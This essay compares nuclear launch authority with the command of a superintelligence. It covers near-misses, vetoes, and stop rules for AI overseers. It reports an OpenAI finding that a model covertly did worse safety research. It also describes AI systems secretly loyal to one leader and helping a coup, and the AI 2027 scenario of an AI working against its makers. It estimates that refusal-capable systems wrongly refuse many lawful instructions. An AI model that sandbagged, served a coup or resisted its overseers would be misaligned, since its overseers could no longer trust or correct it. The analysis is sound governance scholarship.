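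The absence of nuclear use since 1945 does not show whether collective rules or a single decision-maker is safer. Israel has had collective rules since about 1967, Pakistan since 2000 and India since 2003, which adds up to 108 years without a nuclear strike. One person has held the authority in the United States since 1948, in France since 1964 and in North Korea since 2006, which adds up to 160 years, also without a strike. When something has not happened in n years, a common rule of thumb puts the 95% upper confidence limit on its yearly probability at about 3/n. That gives 2.8% for collective rules and 1.9% for a single decision-maker. The true risks could be far below both limits, and either rule could be many times safer than the other without the record showing it.

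### Whether short warning explains the choice

Defenders of sole authority say that a council would be too slow. If warning time had decided the matter, the states closest to their enemies should have put one person in charge. New Delhi and Islamabad are less than 700 kilometres apart. Leaving out air resistance, the curve of the Earth and the time the engine burns, a missile fired at 45 degrees over a distance R takes

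T = √(2R / g)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. For 700 kilometres that is about 380 seconds, or a little over six minutes. A land-based missile takes around 30 minutes between Russia and the United States. Yet India and Pakistan have councils, while the American and Russian presidents decide.

Missile flight time limits how long leaders have to decide only if their state plans to fire before the enemy's warheads land. Pakistan's missile forces did not hold their warheads in peacetime when Lewis and Tertrais wrote, and India traditionally stored its warheads apart from its missiles. Neither country could have fired within six minutes, whoever had the authority to order a launch, so leaving the decision to a council had little disadvantage. France has a submarine at sea that could retaliate hours after an attack, but it still leaves the decision to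 one person.

Lewis and Tertrais find no evidence that rivals take a threat less seriously when several people must agree to carry it out. But few states have collective rules, and no enemy has tested them with a nuclear attack, so the finding only weakly supports a council with a veto. It better supports the milder reform they propose for the United States, which would require the president to confer with the vice president, the defence secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs when time allows, but would not let any of them block the order.

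A country's form of government predicts who can release its nuclear weapons better than warning time does. Countries with a strong president left the decision to the president, while countries run by a cabinet adapted cabinet government to it. Pakistan is harder to fit into this pattern because its council began under a general who had overthrown the cabinet. Lewis and Tertrais suspect that Pakistan's army would want civilians to share responsibility for a nuclear strike, and a council can spread the blame without restraining anyone.

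## People in the chain who doubted, delayed or refused

Several people lower in the chain of command have become famous for preventing a nuclear strike, though historians know of no council that voted one down. Later research has made most of these people's stories less dramatic and clarified what each person knew and how much depended on them.

### Vasily Arkhipov on submarine B-59

In October 1962 four Soviet diesel submarines sailed for Cuba, each carrying one nuclear torpedo. On 27 October American warships hunting one of them, B-59, dropped practice depth charges to make it surface. The Americans did not know about the torpedo. The crew had been out of contact for two days, and the last news they received had suggested war might be about to start.

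In the best-known version, which Peace News retells, Captain Valentin Savitsky ordered the torpedo readied while the submarine was still submerged. He needed two other officers' consent to fire it, and one of them, Vasily Arkhipov, refused. The story of the confrontation comes from Vadim Orlov, who ran the radio intercept team on board.

According to testimony collected by the National Security Archive, the worst moment came later, after B-59 had surfaced that night to charge its batteries. American aircraft flew 20 to 30 metres above the conning tower with searchlights on and fired past the boat. Savitsky took this for an attack, ordered an urgent dive and called for the nuclear torpedo, but a signals officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway. Arkhipov, still on the tower, saw that the Americans were signalling. He called Savitsky back and calmed him down.

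That account comes from Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the submarines. In his version, the order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo. Anatoly Leonenko, a torpedo officer on B-59, remembered Savitsky reaching the control room and giving the order before Arkhipov shouted to him to stop. In his only known public statement, from 1997, Arkhipov left out his own role. The Archive's account mentions no vote among three officers. Arkhipov was chief of staff of the submarine brigade, which gave him influence, but his main advantage seems to have been staying on the tower a few moments longer and seeing the signal.

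### American false alarms in 1979 and 1980

On 9 November 1979 a simulated attack got into the live warning display at NORAD, the American and Canadian air defence command. Ten fighters and the president's emergency command aircraft took off, though the president was not aboard. Defence Secretary Harold Brown explained the alarm to Jimmy Carter in a memo, which Odom passed to Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski (*NORAD False Alarm*, 1979). According to Brown, officers at other command posts noticed anomalies within a minute, because the satellites and radars that sent them data directly showed no missiles. A conference that included senior officers judged the alarm false in less than six minutes. This is hard to reconcile with a later National Security Archive posting, which reports that NORAD concluded after eight minutes that an attack was under way.

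The next serious alarm came at about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, when a display at Strategic Air Command showed two missiles launched from submarines, then more eighteen seconds later. The duty controller ordered bomber crews to start their engines, while colleagues telephoned NORAD, which had detected nothing. Senators Hart and Goldwater investigated, and *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) explains why officers soon disbelieved their screens. The sensors had reported no launches, the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack, and different command posts were seeing different numbers. A faulty chip was replacing zeros with twos in NORAD's routine messages, and NORAD's staff had no display of what they were sending.

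The duty officer at the Pentagon then called a more senior conference, partly to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Calling the conference set off further preparations, and an airborne command post in the Pacific took off after NORAD had confirmed that nothing was coming. Engineers changed the software to recognise the fault, but it did not immediately detect a similar error three days later, according to the US Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980).

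The most famous story from these alarms is probably muddled. Robert Gates, later a CIA director, wrote that Brzezinski woke at 3 a.m. to a call from William Odom, his military assistant. Odom reported 250 Soviet missiles, then 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from calling Carter when Odom rang again to say that other systems showed nothing. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) dates this to 9 November 1979, but PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* puts that day's alarm shortly before 9 a.m. Kimball (2019) dates the call to 3 June 1980, and the figure of 2,200 looks more like that day's fault, which wrote twos in place of zeros. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) describes another call, which Odom received at 4 a.m. on 3 October 1979, about a single missile off Oregon. Brzezinski or Gates may have merged several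 alarms into one.

Officers had good reason to doubt such alarms. In 1979 and the first half of 1980, American command posts held 147 conferences about possible threats to North America, and none of the threats was an attack. If, for illustration, serious false alarms came twice a year and the chance of a real attack were 1% a year, only about one serious alarm in 200 would be real. In a crisis that raised the chance of attack to 1% in a single week, about one in five serious alarms that week would be real. An officer who dismissed every alarm would almost always be right, but would miss a real attack.

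Brown told Carter that human safeguards would prevent any irreversible step. The National Security Archive notes that Scott Sagan was less confident, because the same alarm during a tense period or a Soviet missile test might have led officers to launch bombers or do something worse.

### Stanislav Petrov and the Norwegian rocket

Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the control centre for Soviet early-warning satellites in the early hours of 26 September 1983. His screen showed warnings of one American missile and then four more, all rated at the highest level of reliability. He was supposed to pass the warning to headquarters, but he reported it as a false alarm.

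According to Chatham House, a British research institute, Petrov doubted the warning because he did not think the United States would start a war with five missiles from one base, and because no radar had confirmed the launches. He also knew that the satellites were unreliable, and had spent several weeks debugging the main computer. Even so, he later put the odds that the attack was real at 50/50. Investigators eventually blamed the false alarm on sunlight reflecting onto the sensors.

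Petrov's judgement was good, but he could not have started a war by judging differently. The computer may already have sent the alarm to the General Staff automatically, and several command centres above his would have examined it. The Russian think tank PIR Center argues that assessing the alarm was not his job. Its article is hostile to Petrov, but the point about procedure is sound. The article also finds that his interviews conflict over whether he could use reports from the operators at the monitors. If everyone above him had believed the warning, the Soviet leadership would probably have issued the preliminary command, which made retaliation possible but launched nothing. Petrov stopped the mistake early, before anyone senior had to decide under pressure.

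The Norwegian rocket incident of 1995 may not have involved a difficult decision. On 25 January, American and Norwegian scientists launched a large rocket to study the northern lights. Norway had warned Russia, but the notice did not reach the radar crews, and the Russian system misidentified the rocket as a missile. Boris Yeltsin announced the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Some American writers later called the incident the most dangerous moment of the missile age, and one believed that Yeltsin's generals had advised him to launch.

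Russia Matters' *The Rocket Launch That Didn't Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020) compares these accounts with Russian ones. Pavel Podvig told the site that the alarm probably reached the early-warning headquarters but not Yeltsin, and that officials may well have staged the briefcase scene the next day. The newspaper Kommersant had suggested in 1995 that Moscow wanted to remind the West of its arsenal while the war in Chechnya was damaging Russia's image. Officers at the radar station said they quickly saw that the rocket was heading towards Spitsbergen, away from Russia. On this evidence, nobody refused or delayed an order.

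### Schlesinger in 1974 and Milley in 2021

In August 1974, as Richard Nixon prepared to resign, Defence Secretary James Schlesinger reportedly told commanders to check with him or Secretary of State Henry Kissinger before carrying out any nuclear order from the president.

The evidence for this is thin. History News Network's *The Fast One James Schlesinger Pulled on the Media* argues that the story came from Schlesinger and that no documents or other officials support it. A spoken instruction might leave no documents, so their absence does not settle the matter. But the first press report, as TIME describes it, was about Nixon or an aide contacting military units directly, and the fear seems to have been that troops would block the transfer of power. The nuclear part of the story therefore has weaker support.

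The case of General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, is much better documented. On 8 January 2021, two days after the attack on the Capitol, House Speaker Nancy Pelosi asked him about Donald Trump's power to launch nuclear weapons. Milley assured her that the military would not do anything "illegal or crazy", according to Arms Control Today's *The Military Role in Nuclear Command and Control* (2021). He then gathered senior officers and told them to follow the launch procedure, which included him. In the account by the journalists Bob Woodward and Robert Costa, summarised by The Japan Times (2021), each officer agreed aloud and Milley considered this an oath. Milley told Congress that the meeting was a refresher and that he had not tried to change the process (*General Milley's 8 January phone call with Speaker Pelosi*, 2021).

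Neither instruction had clear legal force. Milley wrote that he was in the "chain of communication" but not the chain of command. Orders pass through the chairman "unless otherwise directed", so a president could bypass him. Nixon could have dismissed Schlesinger. Knight-Boyle writes that subordinates did not have to follow either man's instruction, and that neither man might have been able to stop an order even if he heard about it. Milley's promise to Pelosi went beyond an officer's duty to refuse unlawful orders, because no law lets a general refuse a lawful order that he considers crazy.

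That promise also troubles defenders of civilian control. A general who can block a strike by judging the president unfit could use the same judgement to block a ceasefire or a withdrawal. The Soviet plotters of 1991 also claimed their president was too ill to govern. Greenberg and Jacobson (2021), in *Did Gen. Mark Milley overstep on nuclear launch meeting, call to China?*, point out that Pentagon guidelines do include the chairman in the discussion before a nuclear attack. Milley was therefore entitled to remind officers to consult him, but asking them for something like a personal oath, if he did, is harder to defend.

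### When a leader no longer needs the staff

Arkhipov, Petrov, Schlesinger and Milley could intervene because an order or a warning had to pass through people like them. The American controllers of 1979 and 1980 followed procedures that required them to compare sources. But no rule provided for a staff officer calming a captain on a conning tower, or for a defence secretary quietly asking commanders to check with him. If machines took over these jobs, these informal checks could disappear without anyone deciding to abolish them.

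Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in Forethought's study of AI-enabled coups that even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. AI systems that replaced them could be loyal to a single person. Strikes would be much less effective, and after a coup the leader could replace even the supporters who had helped. The leader would not need to automate the whole army, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces stayed out.

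Such loyalty could arise without anyone plotting it. In one of the study's scenarios, a military rushes to buy robot soldiers during a confrontation with a rival. The robots' developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, but do not specify which takes priority. In some situations, the robots would carry out illegal orders that helped the head of state seize power.

An illegal plan is also harder to keep secret when it needs many people. If it needs 1,000 people and each has an independent 1% chance of warning a court or a newspaper, the chance that nobody does is about 0.004%. If it needs only ten people because AI does the rest, that chance rises to about 90%. One warning can matter even where a few refusals would not, as in a missile squadron whose other crews can outvote those who refuse.

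The study recommends that developers write rules against helping with coups into their models' published instructions and their government contracts, and that independent groups test whether the models follow them. AI systems that do AI research should refuse to give a new model a secret loyalty or help anyone get around security. Developers should also share powerful capabilities with several independent bodies, so that no small group has them alone, and legislatures need their own technical staff. The study suggests that a leader would find it harder to remove safeguards that are already working, so governments and developers need to adopt them before AI can help much with a coup.

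A government could also keep people in a few jobs where their refusal would matter, such as releasing weapons or arresting legislators. This would make those jobs somewhat slower, and it would help only if the AI systems could not do them without people.

### An AI that refuses unlawful orders

Another answer is to build refusal into the AI. *Law-Following AI* (Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers design AI agents to obey the law even when their users tell them to break it, especially when the agents work for governments. The paper calls an agent that would break the law for its user an "AI henchman".

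Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, tells Claude to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately, just as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. To judge legitimacy, Claude should consider whether someone is gaining power through a fair process, remains accountable and acts openly. This goes beyond obeying the law, and the constitution warns that existing laws may fail to prevent dangerous concentrations of power.

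A law-following system would be most useful against plainly illegal orders, such as one to arrest the opposition. It would be less useful against a reckless nuclear strike, because the president has the right to give the order and could argue that it was lawful. Government lawyers might also approve an illegal order in advance, as critics say they did for the American attacks on boats. The system would provide no check if it accepted their opinion, but if it relied on its own, it would be overruling officials on a question of law. When there is no emergency, the system could instead pause and refer the question to a court.

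Anthropic's broader test makes it harder for a leader to rely on a friendly lawyer's approval, but it gives the system more discretion. A leader could still divide an illegal plan into tasks that look harmless separately, much as a missile crew receives a plan and some codes without the reasons for them. A superintelligence might be better than a crew at working out the purpose of its tasks, provided that the copies doing them could compare what each had been asked to do.

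A system that is allowed to refuse instructions will sometimes refuse by mistake. Suppose it receives a million instructions a year, of which ten are unlawful. If it refuses 99% of the unlawful ones and wrongly refuses 0.1% of the rest, it will refuse about 1,000 lawful instructions and ten unlawful ones. Its users would soon want a way to override refusals, and a leader planning a coup would want to use the same override. Overriding a refusal should therefore require people the leader does not control.

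The developer also gains power by deciding when the system refuses. An officer who refuses an order may have to defend the decision at a court martial, but the employees who write a model's rules do not face one. Anthropic's rule against helping Anthropic seize power can protect people only while nobody at the company trains a model without it, and Anthropic's constitution does not fully apply to some of its specialised models. If a system served a government, the legislature could decide which kinds of order it must refuse, and any change could require approval from people outside the company.

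A refusal may also be hidden. Petrov told his superiors what he thought, so they could have overruled him, whereas Schlesinger, if the story is true, kept his instruction from Nixon. In its constitution, Anthropic asks its models to refuse openly and not to do deliberately poor work while pretending otherwise. But training may not produce that behaviour. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (OpenAI, 2026) reported that one of OpenAI's models had done worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. A commander who mistook a hidden refusal for an ordinary failure might keep relying on the system. A court could not review the refusal either, because it would not know about it.

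## What the nuclear record shows about concentrating or dividing authority

When a defence secretary asks commanders to check with him, as James Schlesinger reportedly did, he becomes a second decision-maker, though no rule appoints him. In a 2019 paper for the Nautilus Institute, Alex Wellerstein considers whether states should appoint one openly. He focuses on whether release authority should belong to one person or several, and leaves aside how leaders should reach a decision, who should succeed them, and most of the debate about civilian and military roles.

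### Wellerstein's framework

Wellerstein is less concerned about a "crazy president" who orders a strike on a calm day than about one who responds terribly to a crisis or shows poor judgement encouraged by bellicose advisers. Many people would recognise the resulting order as a mistake but feel bound to carry it out. Most discussion of sole authority starts with the crazy president, and with officers who see that the order is insane and refuse it. Wellerstein thinks this is a poor model because mental illness is often subtle and methodical, and crises are common enough that a bad order may arrive when it looks plausible.

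Nuclear command arrangements differ in who may start an order and who must confirm it. In the simplest, used by the United States and Britain, one leader gives the order and officers pass it on. In another, which is one reading of the French system, the leader starts the order and a second person confirms it. That second person can restrain the leader but cannot start a strike. Russia may let any two of three officials authorise a strike, or it may require the president to be one of the two.

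A rule that requires two officials to agree can fail when one person holds both offices. Wellerstein understood China's system to require the heads of two committees, but Xi Jinping headed both, so in practice one person decided. He concludes that no state should let one person fill two roles that are supposed to check each other. Israel may have solved this problem, since he reports that another minister takes over the second role when the prime minister is also the defence minister.

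He then reviews American proposals for a veto.

| Who would have to agree | Proposal | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Congress, before a first strike | Ron Dellums's bill of 1972; the Markey–Lieu bill of 2017 | Congress would almost never agree, so the rule comes close to a ban on first use |
| A majority of a committee of congressional leaders, before a first strike | Jeremy Stone, 1975 | The president would have to consult a dozen or so people |
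| The next two people in the line of succession | Lisbeth Gronlund, David Wright and Steve Fetter | Small groups are prone to groupthink |
| The defence secretary | A formal version of a veto that many people think already exists | The same, and the president appoints the secretary |
| The attorney general | Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman | A dispute about wisdom becomes one about legal technicalities |
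| The most senior military officer | Wellerstein's hypothetical case | It undermines civilian control |

Limits on first use also leave gaps. If terrorists set off a nuclear device, or a small state fired one missile that failed in flight, it is unclear whether the president could retaliate without any check. Congress is also not always more cautious than the president, since some of its members are more warlike. Bruce Blair proposed instead giving up weapons that must be fired early or lost, which would remove the need for a rapid order.

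Wellerstein does not choose among these, but he concludes that giving the authority to one person is dangerous, whoever that person is, and points out that two-person rules are standard everywhere else in nuclear work. He is most critical of the informal veto. He argues that people who feel safe because a general would stop a reckless president should be willing to write that veto into the rules, and that people who think nobody should have a veto should say so. He mentions Harold Hering, an Air Force major who lost his career in the 1970s after asking during missile training how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. Even if Hering should not have been the one to judge that, someone still has to specify who should.

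### The arguments for one commander and for several

Speed is the most familiar argument for a single commander, and it is strong for a state that could lose its weapons within minutes. Wellerstein answers that a group's authority could pass to one person in circumstances fixed beforehand. Gronlund, Wright and Fetter propose such a rule, under which a president who cannot reach the other two in a reasonable time decides alone. This answers most of the objection, but only if someone other than the president can confirm that the others are out of reach. Otherwise, a president who expected a refusal could choose not to call them.

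Another worry is that an enemy could paralyse a group by killing one member whose consent it needed. The same rule would help, since killing that member would only pass the decision to the others. Wellerstein adds that states have already accepted codes and two-person rules, even though these complicate a launch.

The argument from responsibility is harder to answer. A single commander has nobody else to blame, while each member of a committee may assume that the others have thought the decision through. A large group may also fail to decide at all. Wellerstein cites the sociologist Georg Simmel's 1908 work on group size, which a colleague summarises as finding that two people can get things done but three or more "gum up the works". This finding favours adding a second decision-maker over creating a council of nine. Wellerstein is less impressed by the claim that grave decisions need a single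 mind. It resembles the argument that a ship can have only one captain, which Plato used to defend dictatorship.

Civilian control is another argument for giving the president sole authority. Early in the Cold War, officials expected generals to be more willing than presidents to use the bomb, and Wellerstein thinks they were probably right until at least the 1960s. The political scientist Paul Bracken compared the president's authority to the safety catch on a gun. But two civilians can control the military as well as one can. Mark Milley's case showed that relying on generals to refuse a bad order is itself hard to reconcile with civilian control.

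The main reasons for involving several people are to guard against error, illness and impulse, and to give the decision legitimacy. A second person helps most with illness and impulse, because two people seldom break down or lose their temper at the same moment. A second person helps less with a false alarm, which would probably mislead both. A leader's aims may also change over time, particularly once overwhelming power is within reach, which Patell and Guest call the "type shift" problem. A record of restraint before that point is therefore weak evidence of what the leader will do afterwards.

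### Scarry's "thermonuclear monarchy"

The argument from legitimacy applies even if no one makes a mistake. Scarry's *Thermonuclear Monarchy* argues that the Constitution requires both Congress and citizens to test a decision to go to war. She writes that when one leader can decide alone to use a nuclear weapon, the country is in this respect a monarchy and not a democracy. Harvard Magazine's *Nuclear weapons are incompatible with the U.S. constitution and democracy* (2014) summarises her evidence, including that Congress has not formally declared war since the invention of atomic weapons.

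An elected president who must leave office after two terms is not a monarch in the ordinary sense, and Congress has given a kind of consent to the arsenal by funding it every year. But Scarry's complaint is about the lack of consent to a particular war, which funding the weapons does not provide. Her standard is much harder to meet than Wellerstein's. Requiring the president to get the defence secretary's consent would reduce the danger of a rash order but would still leave out Congress and the public.

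Congress has done little to claim the role she assigns it. *Nuclear Weapons, the War Powers, and the Constitution* reports that in November 2017 a congressional committee considered limits on the president's nuclear authority for the first time in over forty years and failed to agree on any.

### What states have been willing to divide

A state can divide the decision to use nuclear weapons, the work of carrying it out, physical access to the weapons, or the power to stop a launch.

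| Part of the system | Examples of division | Who loses freedom to act alone |
|---|---|---|
| The decision | Councils in India and Pakistan; two ministers in Israel; perhaps three officials in Russia | The leader |
| Execution | Missile crews that turn keys together; two-person rules, which eight of the nine nuclear states claim to have | Crews and technicians |
| Physical access | Coded locks; warheads stored apart from missiles | Local commanders |
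| The power to stop | Chinese launches that abort if one step fails verification; British and American keys for the Thor missile | Crews, and in Thor's case both governments |

States have been much more willing to divide the last three than the first. Even India, which has a council, gives the prime minister the final decision. This is probably because leaders make or approve the rules. A two-person rule for crews protects a president from a rogue colonel without limiting the president's own power, whereas requiring a second vote on the decision itself would limit it. The popularity of sole authority therefore reflects what leaders prefer and is poor evidence that it is safe.

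When leaders shared the decision to use nuclear weapons or accepted a veto, someone else usually already had power over them. Britain provided the bases for the American Thor missiles, Israeli prime ministers depended on coalition partners, and Pakistan's army could overthrow the government. If superintelligence follows this pattern, legislatures and allies that want a share in commanding it should ask for one while its builders still need their money, chips or permission.

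### Eighty years without a mistaken launch

No state has launched a nuclear weapon by mistake in about 80 years, and defenders of the present system can cite that record. Wellerstein dismisses the argument that there has been no major problem "so far", and a short calculation supports him.

Suppose that the risk of a mistaken launch is the same every year, p, and that each year is independent. The chance of 80 years without one is (1 − p)⁸⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

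p = 1 − 0.05^(1/80) ≈ 0.037, or 3.7% a year

| Yearly risk | Chance of 80 years without a mistaken launch | Chance of a further 100 years without one |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.01% | 99% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 92% | 90% |
| 1% | 45% | 37% |
| 3.7% | 5% | 2% |

Eighty years without a mistaken launch do not quite rule out a risk of 3.7% a year, though a risk that high would make a century without one very unlikely. The record also does little to distinguish a risk of 0.01% a year from one of 1%, which is a hundred times greater and would probably produce a disaster within a century. The record is only about 2.2 times as likely under the smaller risk, so someone who thought the two equally plausible in 1945 should now favour the smaller one by roughly two to one. Lowering the upper bound from 3.7% to 0.1% a year would take about 3,000 years without a mistaken launch.

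The real risk was surely far higher in October 1962 than in most other months. The count is also slightly biased, because a mistake that led to a general nuclear war might have left nobody to count it. False alarms and near misses add some information, but nobody knows what fraction of them could have ended in a launch.

We also cannot attribute the years without nuclear use to sole authority. For most of that time the same states also had two-person rules, locks and separate custody, any of which may have prevented it. A superintelligence would start with no record, and its first few safe years would be even weaker evidence for sole authority.

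### Who should command a superintelligence

In his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner uses history to argue for a state chain of command. He says that courts, elections, constitutional limits and officers who refuse illegal orders have restrained governments for centuries, while the special governance structures of AI companies "collapsed the first time they were tested". He adds that the American military could already kill or subdue the population, and that the country does not guard against this by letting private firms keep their own nuclear arsenals. He wants Congress involved, suggests Senate confirmation for the project's key officials, and thinks an alliance modelled on the Quebec Agreement would add checks. He admits that hardly anyone has worked out how the checks would operate.

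Since 1945 the American state has kept generals and contractors from using nuclear weapons on their own. It has not shown that it can restrain a president who wants to use them, because the law places almost no limits on that decision. The older checks also depend on people whom AI could replace, as *Liberty by Design* also points out. Aschenbrenner concedes in a footnote that a chief executive planning a coup would not need the company's employees.

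*America's Superintelligence Project* misreads the precedent more plainly. It proposes mechanisms "analogous to the nuclear chain of command" so that no single person or group can use superintelligence unchecked. But the American nuclear chain of command checks everyone except the president, so a similar system would work well for controlling the project's staff but not its head.

People who want the United States to build superintelligence first usually assume that it would give the country a decisive military advantage over other states. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that, if so, the few people who controlled it would have the same advantage over everyone else in the country, and a coup would be far more likely to succeed. The paper cites an essay by Daniel Deudney and Devanshu Singh, who treat control of a superintelligence as a problem for republican constitutionalism,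 the tradition of setting limits on despotic power. Katzke and Futerman doubt that any limits would hold against a power this great. If none did, the best available outcome might be an enlightened despot. A race would make matters worse because the builders would work fast and in secret.

Patell and Guest's argument holds only if a decisive advantage over nuclear-armed rivals is possible, which they think is far from clear. But seizing power at home might take a much less capable system. Congress has no nuclear deterrent, so a system too weak to defeat China could still be strong enough to overthrow Congress.

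*AI 2027*, a fictional scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, imagines a divided command. Officials and executives form an Oversight Committee for the leading AI company. Later, the full committee must approve any changes to the "Spec", the document that sets out how the AI should behave, and the committee's orders outrank those of any single leader. Every member can read the logs of all the others' dealings with the AI, so nobody can secretly use it to plot against the rest.

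The shared logs are the best idea in the scenario because they address a danger that voting rules miss, that a member who loses the vote will ask the system for help anyway. The committee is still a small group that nobody elected for the purpose. When an opposition candidate says that Congress should control the AI, the vice president answers that Congress would be much too slow. This is the nuclear argument from speed, made in an election campaign rather than during a missile attack. The committee members also wonder whether they need safeguards against themselves, but mostly avoid the question.

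Later writers disagree about whether to improve a central project or avoid having one. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) calls for limits on the AI's authority that a board must approve, and for contingency plans against a power grab from inside. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* suggests, with great uncertainty, that centralising would probably do more harm than good because it concentrates power. It favours measures that would help whether or not projects are centralised.

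Andy Hall, who has worked on oversight of content moderation at Meta, notes in The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) that AI's founders had the same fear. In 2017 Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever warned Elon Musk against a structure for OpenAI that would let him become a dictator if he chose. *The Enlightened Absolutists* draws the constitutional lesson from Polybius, a Greek historian of the Roman Republic. He credited Rome's stability to consuls, a senate and assemblies that could each obstruct the others. He did not think Roman virtue was enough to keep the republic stable.

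Supporters of centralisation reply that a divided country would lose to China. *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us* (2026), an essay in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, answers that the United States can beat China at the frontier of AI but not at centralisation, which an authoritarian state does more easily and with no political penalty. This is a fair point about what the race is for, but it does not show that a plural system would be faster. Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, has moved towards dividing authority. Its *AI 2040*, which the group calls a recommendation and not a prediction, has the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040. The plan would also spread power across more companies and countries, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

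Several projects would have several commanders, any of whom might act recklessly. If each of five commanders had an independent 2% chance of trying to seize power, the chance that at least one tried would be almost 10%. Five commanders would be more dangerous than one with the same 2% chance if the other four could not stop an attempt, either because attack is much easier than defence or because one project is far ahead. If the projects are evenly matched and defence works, most attempts would fail and fewer people would try.

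### Many to start, few to stop

One possible rule combines divided and concentrated authority by requiring many people to start a grave action but only a few to stop it. It would suit a nuclear first strike, where delay usually does little harm, but not retaliation, where delay can help the enemy. The Minuteman vote follows the opposite rule, since two crews can launch even if three others refuse.

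*AI 2027* is a story that splits into two endings when a ten-member committee votes on whether to keep using an AI that may be working against its makers. In one ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue, and the AI eventually kills nearly everyone. In the other, two members change sides and the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. If any four members had been able to call a halt, the committee would have stopped using the AI in both endings.

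How few overseers should be enough to force a stop? Suppose ten overseers act independently, and each has a 1% chance a month of calling a needless stop and a 50% chance of noticing a real danger.

| Votes needed to stop | Needless stops | Chance of stopping a real danger |
|---:|---|---:|
| 1 | About one every 10 months | 99.9% |
| 2 | About one every 20 years | 98.9% |
| 6 | Almost never | 38% |

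Requiring two votes for a stop instead of one removes more than 95% of the needless stops and reduces protection by only one percentage point. A majority rule would miss most real dangers. The figures overstate how well every version of the rule would work, since a skilled deception could fool all ten overseers at once, but they suggest that the right number of votes to require is small and greater than one.

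Overseers who can stop a superintelligence can also do harm by stopping it. If the system is defending hospitals or a power grid against a cyberattack, the attacker could get the defence switched off by bribing, threatening or impersonating enough overseers. An overseer could extort favours from the others by threatening a stop, or halt the system on the day it was helping to count votes. Some work, such as replacing a chemical plant's control software, is most dangerous when half finished. A country that stops alone may also lose its lead. In *AI 2027*, the main argument against pausing is that the Chinese project is two months behind. *AI 2040* deals with this problem through a verified agreement under which both countries hold back.

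The rule therefore has to distinguish a pause from a shutdown. Two overseers might be able to pause the system by putting it into a rehearsed safe state, in which it started nothing new but kept essential defences running. The pause could end after three days unless a majority extended it, and the same two people could not call another for the same reason. Switching off the defences would itself count as a grave action and need as many votes as any other grave action.

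Politicians have begun to discuss stopping AI systems without settling who would do it. The Future of Life Institute's *White House Working Group on AI* reports that the American president voiced some support for an AI "kill switch" after the hacking abilities of new models alarmed officials. A switch that only the president could use would protect the country from a rogue company or machine, but not from a president who commanded the system and wanted it to keep running.

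## A launch is a single act, a superintelligence acts continuously

A kill switch matters more for a superintelligence than for a missile force, because a missile force harms nobody until someone orders a launch. Crews patrol and train, but an officer can serve a whole career without carrying out a launch order. Nuclear command therefore has one kind of act to control. Launches are rare, everyone who turns a key knows what it does, and nobody can call a missile back.

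A superintelligence would be useful only while it was working. It might write software, pay suppliers, run experiments and answer letters on thousands of computers at once. Most of these acts would be harmless alone, and people could reverse many of them, but together they could determine who controls an economy or a government, perhaps without any single act that an observer would recognise as decisive. Codes, keys and the requirement for a second person work by controlling a specific moment of decision, which may not exist in continuous work.

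### How many people it would take to approve everything

Suppose that 100,000 copies of a superintelligence each perform one consequential act a minute, such as making a large payment or changing the software in a power station. Together they would perform 144 million such acts a day. A reviewer who spends one minute on each act can check 480 in an eight-hour shift, so checking every act once would take 300,000 reviewers, and a two-person rule would take 600,000. A staff of 1,000 could check a third of one percent of the acts.

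These numbers are illustrative, and a minute is too short to judge a change to a power station. The problem grows with the system's speed. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* warns that if AI made research 30 times faster, people might need at least 30 times as many hours to review it. The paper proposes a hard limit on the speed-up, which would sacrifice some of the benefit of building the system. Other AI systems could do the reviewing, but people would then have to supervise those systems.

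### How people supervise AI agents today

Companies already face a small version of this problem with AI agents, which can run code, send messages and use other software. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026. Its most detailed evidence comes from Claude Code, a programming agent that by default asks the user to approve each action.

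Users can turn these requests off and accept every action in advance. People with fewer than 50 sessions did this in about 20% of their sessions, and people with 750 sessions did it in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn lasts from the moment the agent starts work until it stops.) Anthropic concludes that experienced users still supervise the agent, by watching it and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, but few of the interruptions seem to have been about danger. Users most often interrupted to correct the agent or supply missing technical information, and next most often because it was slow, stuck or doing too much.

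The median unattended turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, before falling back somewhat. Among agents that Anthropic's customers had built themselves, people seemed to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. Anthropic says one likely reason is that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

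Only 0.8% of the actions taken by customers' agents appeared to be irreversible. If that share held for a superintelligence's 144 million daily acts, about 1.15 million would be irreversible, and a large but feasible staff of 2,400 reviewers could check them all. However, nearly half of the actions in Anthropic's sample came from software engineering, where people can often undo a mistake. If a superintelligence traded, negotiated and ran factories, a larger share of its acts would probably be irreversible.

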